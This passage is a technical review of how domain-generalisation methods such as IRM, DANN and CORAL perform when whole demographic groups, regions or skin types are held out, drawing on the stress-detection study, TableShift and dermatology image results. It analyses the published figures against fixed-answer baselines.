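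The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on stressed and calm periods, for which chance is 50%.

| Method | New healthy people | Patients before the dose | Patients after the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.7 | 65.4 | 68.8 |
| IRM | 79.4 | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| V-REx | 77.4 | 63.3 | 72.0 |
| DANN | 77.0 | 67.2 | 69.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 66.0 | 73.2 |
| HHISS | 83.7 | 71.8 | 78.2 |

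HHISS is the method that Xiao and colleagues propose. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with the IRM penalty.
2. For each person separately, find the connections in the network that matter most for predicting that person's stress.
3. Keep only the connections that matter for everyone, and set the rest to zero.
4. Retrain the whole network with the IRM penalty, also using the original network's graded outputs as targets to limit overfitting.
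5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds.

HHISS is more accurate than ERM by 7.0 points on new healthy people and 7.9 on the patients. Because these gains are similar, the patients remain about nine points behind. Some of the gain may come from HHISS's smaller network, since deleting unimportant connections from an ERM network raised its average on the patients from 67.1% to 70.0%, above IRM's 68.9%.

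The results for plain IRM are more relevant to the argument. The researchers repeated the test with models trained on each set of patient recordings and on 12 people from WESAD, a public dataset from another laboratory. Across the four training sets, they report nine tests on a group other than the one used for training. IRM beat ERM in all nine, by 1.5 to 6.3 points. The tests reuse the same few dozen people, so they are far from independent. Even so, IRM did not beat ERM this consistently in DomainBed or WILDS.

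The study also shows that removing the features that differ between groups does not reliably help a model generalise to a new group. Before their dose, the patients differed significantly from the healthy people in 46 of 340 features during calm tasks and 40 during stressful ones. After the dose, they differed in 14 and 11. Testing 340 features at the 5% level would produce about 17 false positives, so only the counts from before the dose are good evidence of a difference. The researchers then trained a model on the 257 features that did not differ significantly in any comparison. Although choosing these features required information from the patients that a real developer would lack, the model averaged only 65.6% on the patients, below ERM with all the features.

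### How groups of people differ from image styles

Several benchmarks remove differences in prevalence by design. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumour and healthy images in both its training and its test sets, every batch in RxRx1 contains each treatment once, and half the comments in every domain of the toxicity experiment are toxic. Disease prevalence, however, differs between groups of people. Zhao and Gordon's bound shows that matching features between groups with different prevalence forces errors, so DANN and CORAL probably perform better on these datasets than they would across demographic groups.

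How labels are recorded can also differ between groups, whereas a sketch of a dog is as reliably labelled "dog" as a photograph. Koh and colleagues studied 506,283 stops in which New York police suspected a pedestrian of carrying a weapon. A model predicted from the officer's form whether the person had one. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, 36% of the White pedestrians the model flagged had a weapon, compared with 18% of the Hispanic pedestrians and 14% of the Black pedestrians. Training on the same number of examples, all from Black pedestrians, didn't improve the result for Black pedestrians (13%).

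Distribution shift does not explain the large accuracy gap between racial groups, because the model does no better on Black pedestrians when trained only on them. The researchers suspect that biased policing made the records noisier for some groups, and they left the dataset out of WILDS for this reason. Unequal accuracy between racial groups is therefore not enough to show that a model failed to transfer, and no invariance method could have been expected to close this gap.

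The relation between symptoms and disease can also differ from one group of patients to another. Opioids slow the heart, and a recent dose of methadone may blunt the body's response to stress, so a steady pulse is weaker evidence of calm in a patient who has just taken methadone. Photographs and cartoons don't differ in this way. The closest equivalent in the benchmarks is the roofs in PovertyMap.

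Finally, demographic categories are few, and they overlap. CORAL and IRM normally assign each example to one domain, but a comment about a Black Muslim woman belongs to three of the CivilComments identities. Adragna and colleagues dropped comments about more than one of the identities they studied. Koh and colleagues tried group DRO with 512 domains, one for every combination of label and identities, and it did no better than with a handful of domains.

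An unseen demographic group can also be easier to generalise to than an unseen benchmark domain, because it overlaps more with the training data. Sketches lack the colour and texture of photographs, but a racial group missing from the training data still includes men and women, old and young, many of them with the same diseases as people in other groups. Poor results on sketches may therefore overstate how badly a model would perform on an unseen demographic group.

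### The case for relying on the benchmarks anyway

The best argument that the benchmarks are still informative is that they give invariance methods unusually favourable conditions. WILDS provides 1,252 reviewers or more than 200 cameras as domains, while a dataset split by race may provide only four groups. If an invariance penalty doesn't produce useful stable features with a thousand domains, it is unlikely to do so with four. CORAL and IRM also score slightly below ERM on unseen countries and reviewers, the domains closest to groups of people, much as they do on most of the other WILDS datasets.

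This is a reasonable argument for predicting that adding a penalty will bring little or no gain over ERM on a new group. It is not decisive, because IRM did gain over ERM in the stress study with only 32 domains, and sometimes with fewer. Koh and colleagues also warn that robustness need not carry over from one kind of shift to another, citing a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. On most WILDS datasets, the search selected the smallest penalty weight in its range. The resulting models were as close to ERM as the search permitted, so their scores are weak evidence about truly invariant features.

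The drop in accuracy on new domains varies widely with the kind of domain. ERM loses about 3 points on new Amazon reviewers, 6 on new countries in Geo-YFCC and 23 on the new hospital in Camelyon17. We can't tell from these figures how much accuracy would drop on a new racial group or skin tone, and the drop could be outside this range.

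## Survey data with a racial or social group held out

TableShift comes closest among the standard benchmarks to testing step 5 directly, because several of its tasks hold out people by race, disability, education, insurance or poverty. Gardner and colleagues built it from US surveys, hospital records and similar tables, in which a row usually describes one person and the columns hold facts such as age, income or smoking. Each of the 15 tasks is a yes/no question, for example whether someone has diabetes. They compared 19 methods:

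- four standard models: a plain neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and three models that add up many small decision trees, among them XGBoost and CatBoost
- five neural networks designed for tables
- four methods that minimise a worst-case error, such as group DRO
- six domain generalisation methods: DANN, CORAL, MMD, IRM, V-REx and MixUp, which trains on blends of examples from different domains

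The domain generalisation methods all train an MLP, so the fairest baseline is an MLP with ordinary training. Gardner and colleagues tuned every method over 100 trials and kept the model with the best in-domain accuracy, a selection rule that can disadvantage invariance penalties.

Every task has a shift gap because the researchers required one. They kept a split suggested by earlier research if the accuracy of tuned tree models fell by at least one point. Otherwise they held out each possible value in turn and looked for the largest drop. Splitting the sepsis task by hospital produced no gap, so they split it by length of stay instead. The benchmark therefore gives a poor estimate of how often models lose accuracy on a new group, or how much they lose on average.

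### Which people are missing

Seven tasks hold out a group of people defined by a personal or social characteristic. The table gives the share of "yes" answers in the training group and in the held-out group. It then gives the held-out accuracy of a baseline that always predicts the training group's more common answer, and of CatBoost, one of the strongest models overall.

| Task | Held-out people | Share of "yes" | Fixed answer | CatBoost |
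|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Everyone except White non-Hispanic people | 12.7% → 17.4% | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| Public health insurance | People with disabilities | 22.4% → 63.6% | 36.4 | 69.0 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school education | 3.4% → 5.2% | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Death in hospital | Patients on Medicare or Medicaid | 8.5% → 12.4% | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Patients on Medicare | 39.8% → 45.6% | 54.4 | 67.4 |
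| High blood lead in children | Children in low-income families | 2.9% → 8.0% | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 40.2% → 58.4% | 41.6 | 59.9 |

(Medicare is the US public insurance for older people and some disabled people, and Medicaid is for people on low incomes.)

"Yes" is more common in the held-out group in all seven tasks. CatBoost beats giving everyone the same answer in six of them. On blood lead, all twelve methods that could run scored 97.1% in-domain and 92.0% on the poorer children. Answering "no" for every child gets the same scores, so this task can't be used to compare the methods.

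The insurance task shows the largest failure. CatBoost falls from 81.4% on people without disabilities to 69.0% on people with them. The MLP falls to 61.2%, below the 63.6% that always answering "yes" would have scored. Much of this is probably concept shift, since a disability can legally entitle someone to public insurance that a person of the same age and income would not otherwise get. More data from people without disabilities would not have taught the model that rule. Gardner and colleagues could not run any invariance method on this task because it had only one training group.

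### The diabetes task

The data for the diabetes task come from a telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with 1.4 million respondents over four survey years. The columns cover weight, smoking, diet, exercise, income, education and other illnesses. Gardner and colleagues chose the racial split because medical studies tend to recruit mostly White participants, while every other racial or ethnic group in the official statistics has a higher risk of diabetes. The label records whether respondents have ever been told that they have diabetes, so people with undiagnosed diabetes count as non-diabetic. The label would therefore be less reliable for groups with less access to doctors.

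| Method | White non-Hispanic respondents | All other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no diabetes" | 87.3 | 82.6 |
| DANN, IRM, V-REx, MMD | 87.3 | 82.6 |
| CORAL | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| MLP with ordinary training | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Group DRO | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| CatBoost | 87.7 | 83.3 |

Diabetes affects 12.7% of White respondents and 17.4% of the rest, so a model that always predicts "no" is 87.3% accurate in-domain and 82.6% accurate on the held-out groups. DANN, IRM, V-REx and MMD have exactly these scores, which means they did no better than this majority-class baseline. Even the best models beat it by only 0.4 points in-domain and 0.7 points on the held-out groups, so by this measure no method learned much.

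Equal scores suggest, but don't prove, that the four methods always answered "no". A model that flags 1,000 people, exactly 500 of whom have diabetes, is as accurate as one that flags nobody. MMD must have flagged at least a few people, because its confidence interval for the held-out groups runs from 82.5% to 82.8%, while the interval for the other three methods runs from 82.4% to 82.7%. All four were tested on the same respondents, so different intervals mean different numbers of correct answers.

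The shift gap is also easy to misread. The fixed answer has a gap of −4.7 points, simply because prevalence is 4.7 points higher in the held-out groups, and CatBoost's gap is −4.4. A model's accuracy is

$$p\cdot\text{(share of ill people it detects)}+(1-p)\cdot\text{(share of healthy people it clears)},$$

where p is the prevalence. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, reused this task and also plotted balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares. Their best models reached only about 55%, where chance is 50%. A model with an accuracy of 87.7% and a balanced accuracy of 55% detects about 11% of the people with diabetes and clears about 99% of the others. If it did exactly as well on both kinds of people in the held-out groups, its accuracy would still fall by 0.047 × (0.99 − 0.11), or about 4.1 points. Nearly the whole gap is therefore what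 one would expect from the difference in prevalence, even if the model transferred perfectly.

The test set also pools all the other racial and ethnic groups, so the published accuracy does not distinguish Black respondents from Asian or Hispanic ones. A model could do much worse on one of these groups without lowering the overall accuracy much.

### One training group or several

An invariance penalty needs at least two training domains, and it is unclear whether the diabetes task has them. Gardner and colleagues describe the training domain as White non-Hispanic respondents only, but their summary table lists the task as having several training domains, and they ran all the domain generalisation methods on it. The TableShift documentation also describes a single group, while the project's README, as copied on ecosyste.ms' *TableShift* page, lists several training domains. Nastl and Hardt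 include the task among those without two sufficiently large training domains, and did not run IRM or REx on it.

None of these descriptions explains what the penalties compared. With only one group, V-REx would have a penalty of zero and reduce to the ordinary MLP, which scored 87.7% and 83.2%. V-REx scored 87.3% and 82.6%, so either the penalty compared some smaller groups or the training differed in another way, such as the settings tried in the search. Either way, the penalty did not compare several racial groups with another held out. The only task in the benchmark that holds out race therefore tests training on White respondents and predicting for everyone else, so it does not test whether features that are invariant across some racial groups also work in another.

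### The same arithmetic on other tasks

Three tasks with more varied training data allow the same check. The unemployment task holds out people without a high-school education and trains on people with various higher levels of education. The food stamps task holds out one of the ten census regions. The readmission task predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It holds out patients who first arrived through the emergency room and trains on those admitted through 20 other routes. The table gives accuracy in-domain and then on the held-out domain.

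| Method | Unemployment | Food stamps | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 96.6 → 94.8 | 80.9 → 78.0 | 58.4 → 50.6 |
| DANN | 96.6 → 94.8 | 80.9 → 78.0 | 58.4 → 50.6 |
| V-REx | 87.3 → 80.0 | 80.9 → 78.0 | 58.4 → 50.6 |
| IRM | 96.6 → 94.8 | 81.2 → 79.5 | 59.5 → 55.0 |
| MMD | 96.6 → 95.3 | 81.3 → 78.6 | 62.6 → 57.0 |
| CORAL | 96.4 → 95.0 | 81.8 → 79.3 | 62.2 → 57.1 |
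| MLP with ordinary training | 97.3 → 96.0 | 84.1 → 81.5 | 64.8 → 61.2 |
| CatBoost | 97.3 → 96.2 | 84.9 → 82.5 | 65.9 → 61.8 |

DANN matched the fixed answer's score on all three tasks, as it had on diabetes. These eight matches, each to a tenth of a point, would be very unlikely unless DANN was giving the fixed answer itself. V-REx matched it on food stamps, readmission and diabetes, and IRM matched it on unemployment and diabetes. CORAL and MMD mostly learned something, but ordinary training did better.

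On unemployment, V-REx did much worse than giving the same answer every time. Invariance can't explain that, because any network can ignore its input and give a fixed answer, so the training probably went wrong. Gardner and colleagues took their ranges of penalty settings from DomainBed's image experiments, and they knew of no earlier use of these methods on tabular data. A very large penalty weight pushes a network towards constant features, so a poorly suited range may also explain some of the cases that matched the fixed answer.

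Models trained without invariance penalties can also collapse to a fixed answer. On the task of predicting death in hospital, always giving the same answer scores 91.5% and 87.6%. IRM, V-REx, CORAL, DANN and MMD all came within 0.2 points of those scores, as did ordinary neural networks such as ResNet and TabTransformer. Only the tree models clearly beat the fixed answer in-domain.

Averaging over tasks gives a clearer ranking, provided that every method has the same tasks. Gardner and colleagues' averages for standard models cover all ten tasks with several training domains. The averages for the domain generalisation methods cover nine, because the tenth has about 700 schools as domains, which was too many for those methods to handle. The missing task has by far the largest gap in the benchmark, about −34 points. Averages over the nine shared tasks, calculated from the published scores,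 are as follows:

| Method | In-domain | Held-out domain | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3 | 81.8 | −3.5 |
| MLP with ordinary training | 83.5 | 79.5 | −4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2 | 79.1 | −4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4 | 77.7 | −4.7 |
| MMD | 82.5 | 77.4 | −5.1 |
| DANN | 81.6 | 77.0 | −4.6 |
| IRM | 80.0 | 74.9 | −5.1 |
| V-REx | 78.6 | 72.0 | −6.6 |
| Always the more common answer | 78.9 | 72.5 | −6.4 |

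On the shared tasks, the invariance penalties lower in-domain accuracy without shrinking the average gap. The shrinkage that Gardner and colleagues reported seems to come from the school task, which counts against the standard models only. DANN has a smaller gap than the MLP on two tasks, but this brought no real gain, because the two methods are within 0.1 points of each other on the held-out people. On the income task, which holds out New England, accuracy falls from 81.5% to 81.2% for DANN and from 82.8% to 81.3% for the MLP. On the task that predicts long stays in intensive care, it falls from 59.4% to 54.5% for DANN and from 59.9% to 54.4% for the MLP.

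### Choosing causal features by hand

These results concern penalties that may not have found stable features. Nastl and Hardt took a more direct route and selected the features themselves, using medical and social research. They took 14 tasks from TableShift and added two, on the use of medical care and on poverty. For each task they sorted the features into groups, and their diabetes example shows how:

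- **Causal** features almost certainly influence the label, and the label hardly influences them. For diabetes, these are sex, education, former smoking and marital status.
- **Arguably causal** features include the causal ones, plus those where influence may run in both directions or is only plausible. Obesity can lead to diabetes, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain.
- **Anti-causal** features are effects of the label. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure and heart disease.

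They then trained about 42,000 models, both standard and domain generalisation, on the causal features, the arguably causal features and all features. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all features had the highest accuracy both in-domain and on the held-out domain, allowing for error bars. Those trained on the arguably causal features came next, and those trained on the causal features came last. Some tasks had very few causal features. For example, they counted only five of the 7,491 features for predicting death in hospital as causal.

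The plots include a constant predictor, which explains part of the result. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features mostly predicted the more common answer. They were not more stable either, since the shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks. The causal features had the smaller gap only for death in hospital, because the model predicted that every patient would survive.

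Features that are effects of the label also helped. Adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy on the held-out domain in all five tasks that had them, including diabetes. This makes sense for diabetes, because high blood pressure is a warning sign in people of any race even though it doesn't cause the disease.

Nastl and Hardt's explanation is that if two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and p(y|x) is the same in both, then the best prediction for each kind of person is also the same. A model that comes close to the best predictor on all features in one domain will therefore do so in the other, and dropping features only discards information. Causal features predict better if the domains differ strongly in how the other features relate to the label, as the theory assumes. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, this shift had to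 be strong.

Nastl and Hardt also ran IRM, REx and three related methods on the eight tasks that had at least two large training domains. Three of these tasks hold out people by education or insurance. None of the methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. IRM was indistinguishable from a standard model restricted to the causal or arguably causal features in three of the eight tasks, and REx in four. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the penalties may have found something like the causal features, or that the scores may be similar only because both kinds of model predict poorly.

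They also looked for stable features in these tables with invariant causal prediction, an older statistical method that searches for sets of features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Of the six tasks they could apply it to, it rejected every possible set of features in four, identified no causal features in the voting task, and selected two for unemployment. Very large samples can lead such a test to reject sets over tiny, harmless differences, and some of these samples had more than 70,000 people. But the method also rejected every set for readmission, which had only about 4,300.

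Social scientists would not be surprised that a cause can have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less so in California. They also describe a case where causal reasoning should help. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. A model trained on those records would predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma and might recommend sending them home.

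### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the hand-picked features did not meet the theory's main condition. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of each feature's estimated concept shift for three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage: income, public insurance and voting. Many of the features with the largest concept shift were ones that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task. Many of the other features hardly shifted.

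In the insurance task, for example, two of the shifting "causal" features record difficulty with memory or concentration and difficulty with seeing. The held-out group is people with disabilities, so almost by definition nobody in the training group reported either difficulty, and a model can't learn the effect of a feature that never varies in its training data.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate their point with simulated data from

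$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}+\text{noise},$$

where x is the causal feature, **r** a list of other features, and s the strength of their link to y. They trained linear models with s = 1. When the test data also had s = 1, the model with all features won, and when the link reversed to s = −1, the model with x alone won. The case with one extra feature shows how far the link has to weaken. If r, b and the noise all have size 1 and r is independent of x, the model with all features has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² in a new domain, and the model with x alone has 1 + s². The first is smaller as long as s is above one half. The unstable feature is worth keeping until its link has lost half its strength.

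The simulation generates y from both x and **r**, so on the usual reading **r** is also a cause of y, though its effect changes. The experiment therefore supports choosing stable features over unstable ones, whether or not the features are causes.

The reply convincingly explains why the causal selections did poorly. According to the reply, unrecorded causes can also make a true causal feature look unstable. But it doesn't offer a better selection for these tasks, and checking a feature for concept shift, as in the plots, requires labelled data from the held-out domain, which a developer facing an unseen group doesn't have.

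### Unrecorded causes

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues develop the point about unrecorded causes in *When Shifts Happen* (2026), which was presented at the machine learning conference ICLR and first appeared as *When Shift Happens* (2025). They ask why ordinary models perform about as well as methods designed for new domains, and why adding non-causal features helps.

Their explanation is hidden confounding. Suppose an unrecorded factor U, such as the local economy, influences both the features and the label, and its distribution differs between domains. Then covariate shift, label shift and concept shift can all occur at once, even if the features and label have the same joint distribution in every domain among people with the same U.

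They break down how much a model's prediction Ŷ reveals about the label Y. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and is zero when the two are unrelated. With E for the domain and φ for the features, the breakdown is

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\phi;Y\mid E)+\tfrac12\big[I(\phi;E)-I(\phi;E\mid Y)\big]+\tfrac12\big[I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid\phi)\big]-I(\phi;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

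The first term is what the features reveal about the label within each domain, and the last is what the final classifier fails to use. Three of the terms in between correspond to the three kinds of invariance:

| Term | Zero under | Sign in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| I(φ; E) | Marginal invariance | Plus |
| I(φ; E \| Y) | Conditional invariance | Minus |
| I(Y; E \| φ) | Invariant prediction | Minus |

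DANN, CORAL and MMD aim for marginal invariance, which removes a term that helps the model. For example, if the label's prevalence differs between groups, the distribution of a feature that predicts the label perfectly should differ too.

Reddy and colleagues prove that when U influences both the inputs and the label, and one of these also causes the other, the terms in the two brackets cancel, leaving the information within each domain minus the part the classifier fails to use. Under those conditions, a developer should look for more informative features. They also show that features which neither cause the label nor result from it can help, because they carry information about U and so reduce concept shift. Insurance through an employer is a plausible example from Nastl and Hardt's income task. It doesn't determine a person's income but does indicate their economic circumstances, and removing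 it lowered accuracy in the held-out region. The breakdown describes only the domains that E covers, so it guarantees nothing about a group outside them.

Their experiments use Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features. The first three columns give accuracy on the held-out domain:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features | All features, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
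| MLP | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 |

Every method does better with all features than with the causal ones, by 2.7 to 7.1 points. The arguably causal features do slightly better than all features for three of the five methods, so the advantage of all features is less uniform than in Nastl and Hardt's study. IRM scores 8 to 11 points below the MLP with every feature set. V-REx is the only method that is more accurate on the held-out domain than in-domain, but it is also the least accurate or nearly so, which is a good reason not to rank methods by their shift gap.

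### Shifts between groups and between states

How much p(y|x) differs between demographic groups is partly an empirical question, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tried to measure it. They took five tables that researchers often use to study fairness, including one from the same telephone survey as the diabetes task. In each, they trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. For a well-known income dataset, that meant training on White men and testing on non-White women. Their measure, relative regret, compares the model's error on the new group with that of the best model for that group:

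$$\text{relative regret}=\frac{\text{error of the transferred model}}{\text{lowest error possible on the new group}}-1.$$

A model with a 12% error where 10% was possible has a relative regret of 20%. Regret was small in all five tables, which suggests that models trained on one group were nearly as accurate as possible on the other.

Moves between places gave a very different result. Liu and colleagues looked at 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. They split each fall into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between input and label. In 87% of the pairs, the changed relation accounted for more than half the fall (a summary in the same paper puts the figure at 80%). Some of their examples:

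| Task | Trained on → tested on | Fall in accuracy | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

In the last row, the researchers created a shift by changing the mix of ages, with both ages present in training. The result shows that covariate shift alone can also cause a large fall. Within one state, the unrecorded economic conditions are presumably similar for everyone. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns cause the concept shift between places, which fits Reddy and colleagues' explanation. They also found a weak correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy where concept shift was strong, whereas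 Gardner and colleagues found a clear linear relationship across tasks. The two findings are compatible because pooling easy and hard tasks produces a linear relationship by itself.

If p(y|x) differs little between racial groups in surveys, ordinary training (ERM) is already close to the best strategy, and an invariance penalty can add little. A tie with ERM on a held-out race would then mean that both methods generalise well to that race, and the failures to generalise would come from differences between places.

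Relative regret can miss important differences, though. On the diabetes task, always answering "no" has an error of 17.4% on the held-out groups, compared with 16.7% for CatBoost. Its regret relative to CatBoost is only 4%, although it detects no cases of diabetes. A model trained on the held-out groups might have a lower error, which would raise that figure somewhat.

A change in risk also affects the most accurate prediction only when the risk crosses 50%. Suppose people with a certain weight, age and diet have a 15% risk of diabetes in one racial group and a 25% risk in another. The most accurate prediction is "no diabetes" for both, so ignoring the difference doesn't reduce accuracy or increase regret, even though the difference would matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whom to test.

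## Medical images: new skin tones and new hospitals

Researchers can hide a person's race in a survey table by deleting a column, but they can't do this with a medical image. Skin tone affects most of the pixels in a photograph of a rash, and neural networks can infer age, sex and race from a chest X-ray far better than radiologists can. Hiding group membership in an image therefore requires adding a penalty during training, which makes medical imaging a natural place to try invariance methods on groups of people. A few teams have left whole skin types out of the training data. A larger study trained models on every group at one hospital and tested them at others.

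### Training on two skin types and testing on four

The design comes from Groh and colleagues, whose network did worse on skin types further from those it was trained on. For example, after training on types 3 and 4, it classified the condition correctly in 21.1% of type 5 images and 13.0% of type 2, compared with 12.1% of type 6 and 10.0% of type 1. Two teams repeated the design in 2022 with methods meant to make the features invariant to skin type, and both trained an ERM network for comparison.

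Pakzad, Abhishek and Hamarneh (2022), in *CIRCLe*, kept the task of choosing among 114 conditions. Their method works as follows:

1. A separate network learns to repaint a photograph so that the same lesion appears on a different skin type.
2. For each training photograph, the method picks another skin type at random and makes a repainted copy.
3. The classifier computes features for the original and the copy.
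4. Training minimises the ordinary error plus the squared distance between the two sets of features.

The penalty compares each photograph only with its own copy, so it doesn't push two groups with different rates of a disease towards the same overall distribution of features. It therefore avoids the problem that unequal prevalence causes for DANN and CORAL.

*FairDisCo* (Du, Hers and colleagues, 2022) uses an easier task, classifying images as benign tumour, malignant tumour or "non-neoplastic" (not a tumour). As in DANN, the feature extractor is trained against an extra classifier, which here predicts skin type, to encourage marginal invariance. The full method also has a term that pulls images of the same class together, but it did better on unseen skin types without this term, so the table shows the version that only removes skin type. All figures are percentage accuracies.

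| Trained on | Tested on | 114 conditions, ERM | 114 conditions, CIRCLe | 3 classes, fixed answer | 3 classes, ERM | 3 classes, skin type removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types 1–2 | Type 3 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| Types 1–2 | Type 4 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| Types 1–2 | Type 5 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| Types 1–2 | Type 6 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
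| Types 3–4 | Type 1 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 69.6 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Types 3–4 | Type 2 | 27.4 | 28.5 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| Types 3–4 | Type 5 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 80.0 | 86.8 | 85.5 |
| Types 3–4 | Type 6 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| Types 5–6 | Type 1 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Types 5–6 | Type 2 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Types 5–6 | Type 3 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 71.9 | 74.7 | 74.1 |
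| Types 5–6 | Type 4 | 28.0 | 29.3 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |

(The fixed answer is "non-neoplastic" for every image. Its scores follow from the class counts that Du and colleagues published.)

CIRCLe beats ERM in all twelve rows, by 0.2 to 1.9 points, but the rows come from only three pairs of networks, one pair for each training set, so they are weaker evidence than twelve separate comparisons would be. The gains on type 6, of 0.2 and 0.6 points, amount to about one and four photographs out of 635. Pakzad and colleagues trained the repainting network on the same images as the classifier in their main experiment, but it is unclear whether they did so here. If they did, then when the training types were 1 and 2, the network could only convert between those two types, and the penalty was never applied to anything resembling dark skin.

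Better ordinary training helped far more than the penalty. Pakzad and colleagues' ERM network beat Groh and colleagues' original network by 11.1, 13.8 and 7.5 points on the three splits, and the penalty added another 1.1, 1.3 and 1.1 points.

Pakzad and colleagues also trained CIRCLe without any images of types 5 and 6 and tested it on all types together. Accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 48.8% with the full training data. They took this as a sign that the method generalises well to minority groups. But types 5 and 6 make up only about 13% of the images, so if the whole 4.5-point loss came from them, accuracy on those types dropped by roughly 35 points.

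The evidence from FairDisCo is weaker. Removing skin type information raised average accuracy on the three splits by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points. It beat ERM in eight of the twelve rows of results, while the full method beat ERM in six. When trained on skin types 1 and 2 and tested on type 6, the full method scored 77.3%, four points below ERM. Du and colleagues suggest that the full method's extra term improves the features only for skin types that occur in training.

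For this task, comparing each method with the fixed answer "non-neoplastic" matters more than comparing the methods with each other. ERM trained on types 1 and 2 beats the fixed answer by 8.3 points on type 3 and 4.7 on type 4, but falls short by 0.5 points on type 5 and 2.0 on type 6. Raw accuracy hides this decline because it stays near 80% throughout, while the share of non-neoplastic images rises from 72% for type 3 to 83% for type 6. The network may still have learned something where it scores below the fixed answer, because Du and colleagues trained on equal numbers of images from each condition, which makes a network more likely to classify an image as a tumour.

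Aayushman, Gaddey and colleagues (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Skin Disease Image Classification by Alignment with Clinical Labels*, reported larger gains with PatchAlign. This method keeps FairDisCo's penalty against skin type, but also cuts each photograph into patches and matches them to numerical representations of the condition names. A learned mask gives less weight to irrelevant patches, and an additional label for healthy skin gives normal patches a label to match.

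| Trained on | FairDisCo, as rerun | PatchAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Types 1–2 | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| Types 3–4 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| Types 5–6 | 71.5 | 77.6 |

PatchAlign scored 84.6% on type 6 after training on types 1 and 2, one point above the fixed answer. Not all of the gain can be credited to its features depending less on skin tone. Aayushman and colleagues give no ERM score on the unseen types, and their rerun of FairDisCo scored below Du and colleagues' ERM on all three splits. PatchAlign also uses a newer kind of network, a vision transformer. With all skin types in training, switching FairDisCo to that network raised its accuracy from 85.1% to 87.0%, about half the way to PatchAlign's 88.6%.

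### Training on two groups of skin types and testing on the third

A more recent study by Di Salvo and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison of the standard methods. It divided the same photographs into three skin-tone groups, types 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and held out each in turn. This left two groups for the penalties to compare, the minimum they need. Every method trained a small network on top of fixed features from DINOv2 and used DomainBed's default settings. The table gives the AUROC on the held-out group, averaged over five runs. A model that always gives the most common answer can have high accuracy but not a high AUROC.

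| Method | Types 1–2 held out | Types 3–4 held out | Types 5–6 held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.9 | 82.9 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| IRM | 76.6 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 78.5 |
| V-REx | 79.2 | 82.4 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| DANN | 79.9 | 82.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CDANN | 79.7 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| MMD | 78.8 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| CORAL | 78.8 | 82.4 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.2 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
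| Hyperbolic ERM | 81.9 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| HypCBC | 82.3 | 86.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

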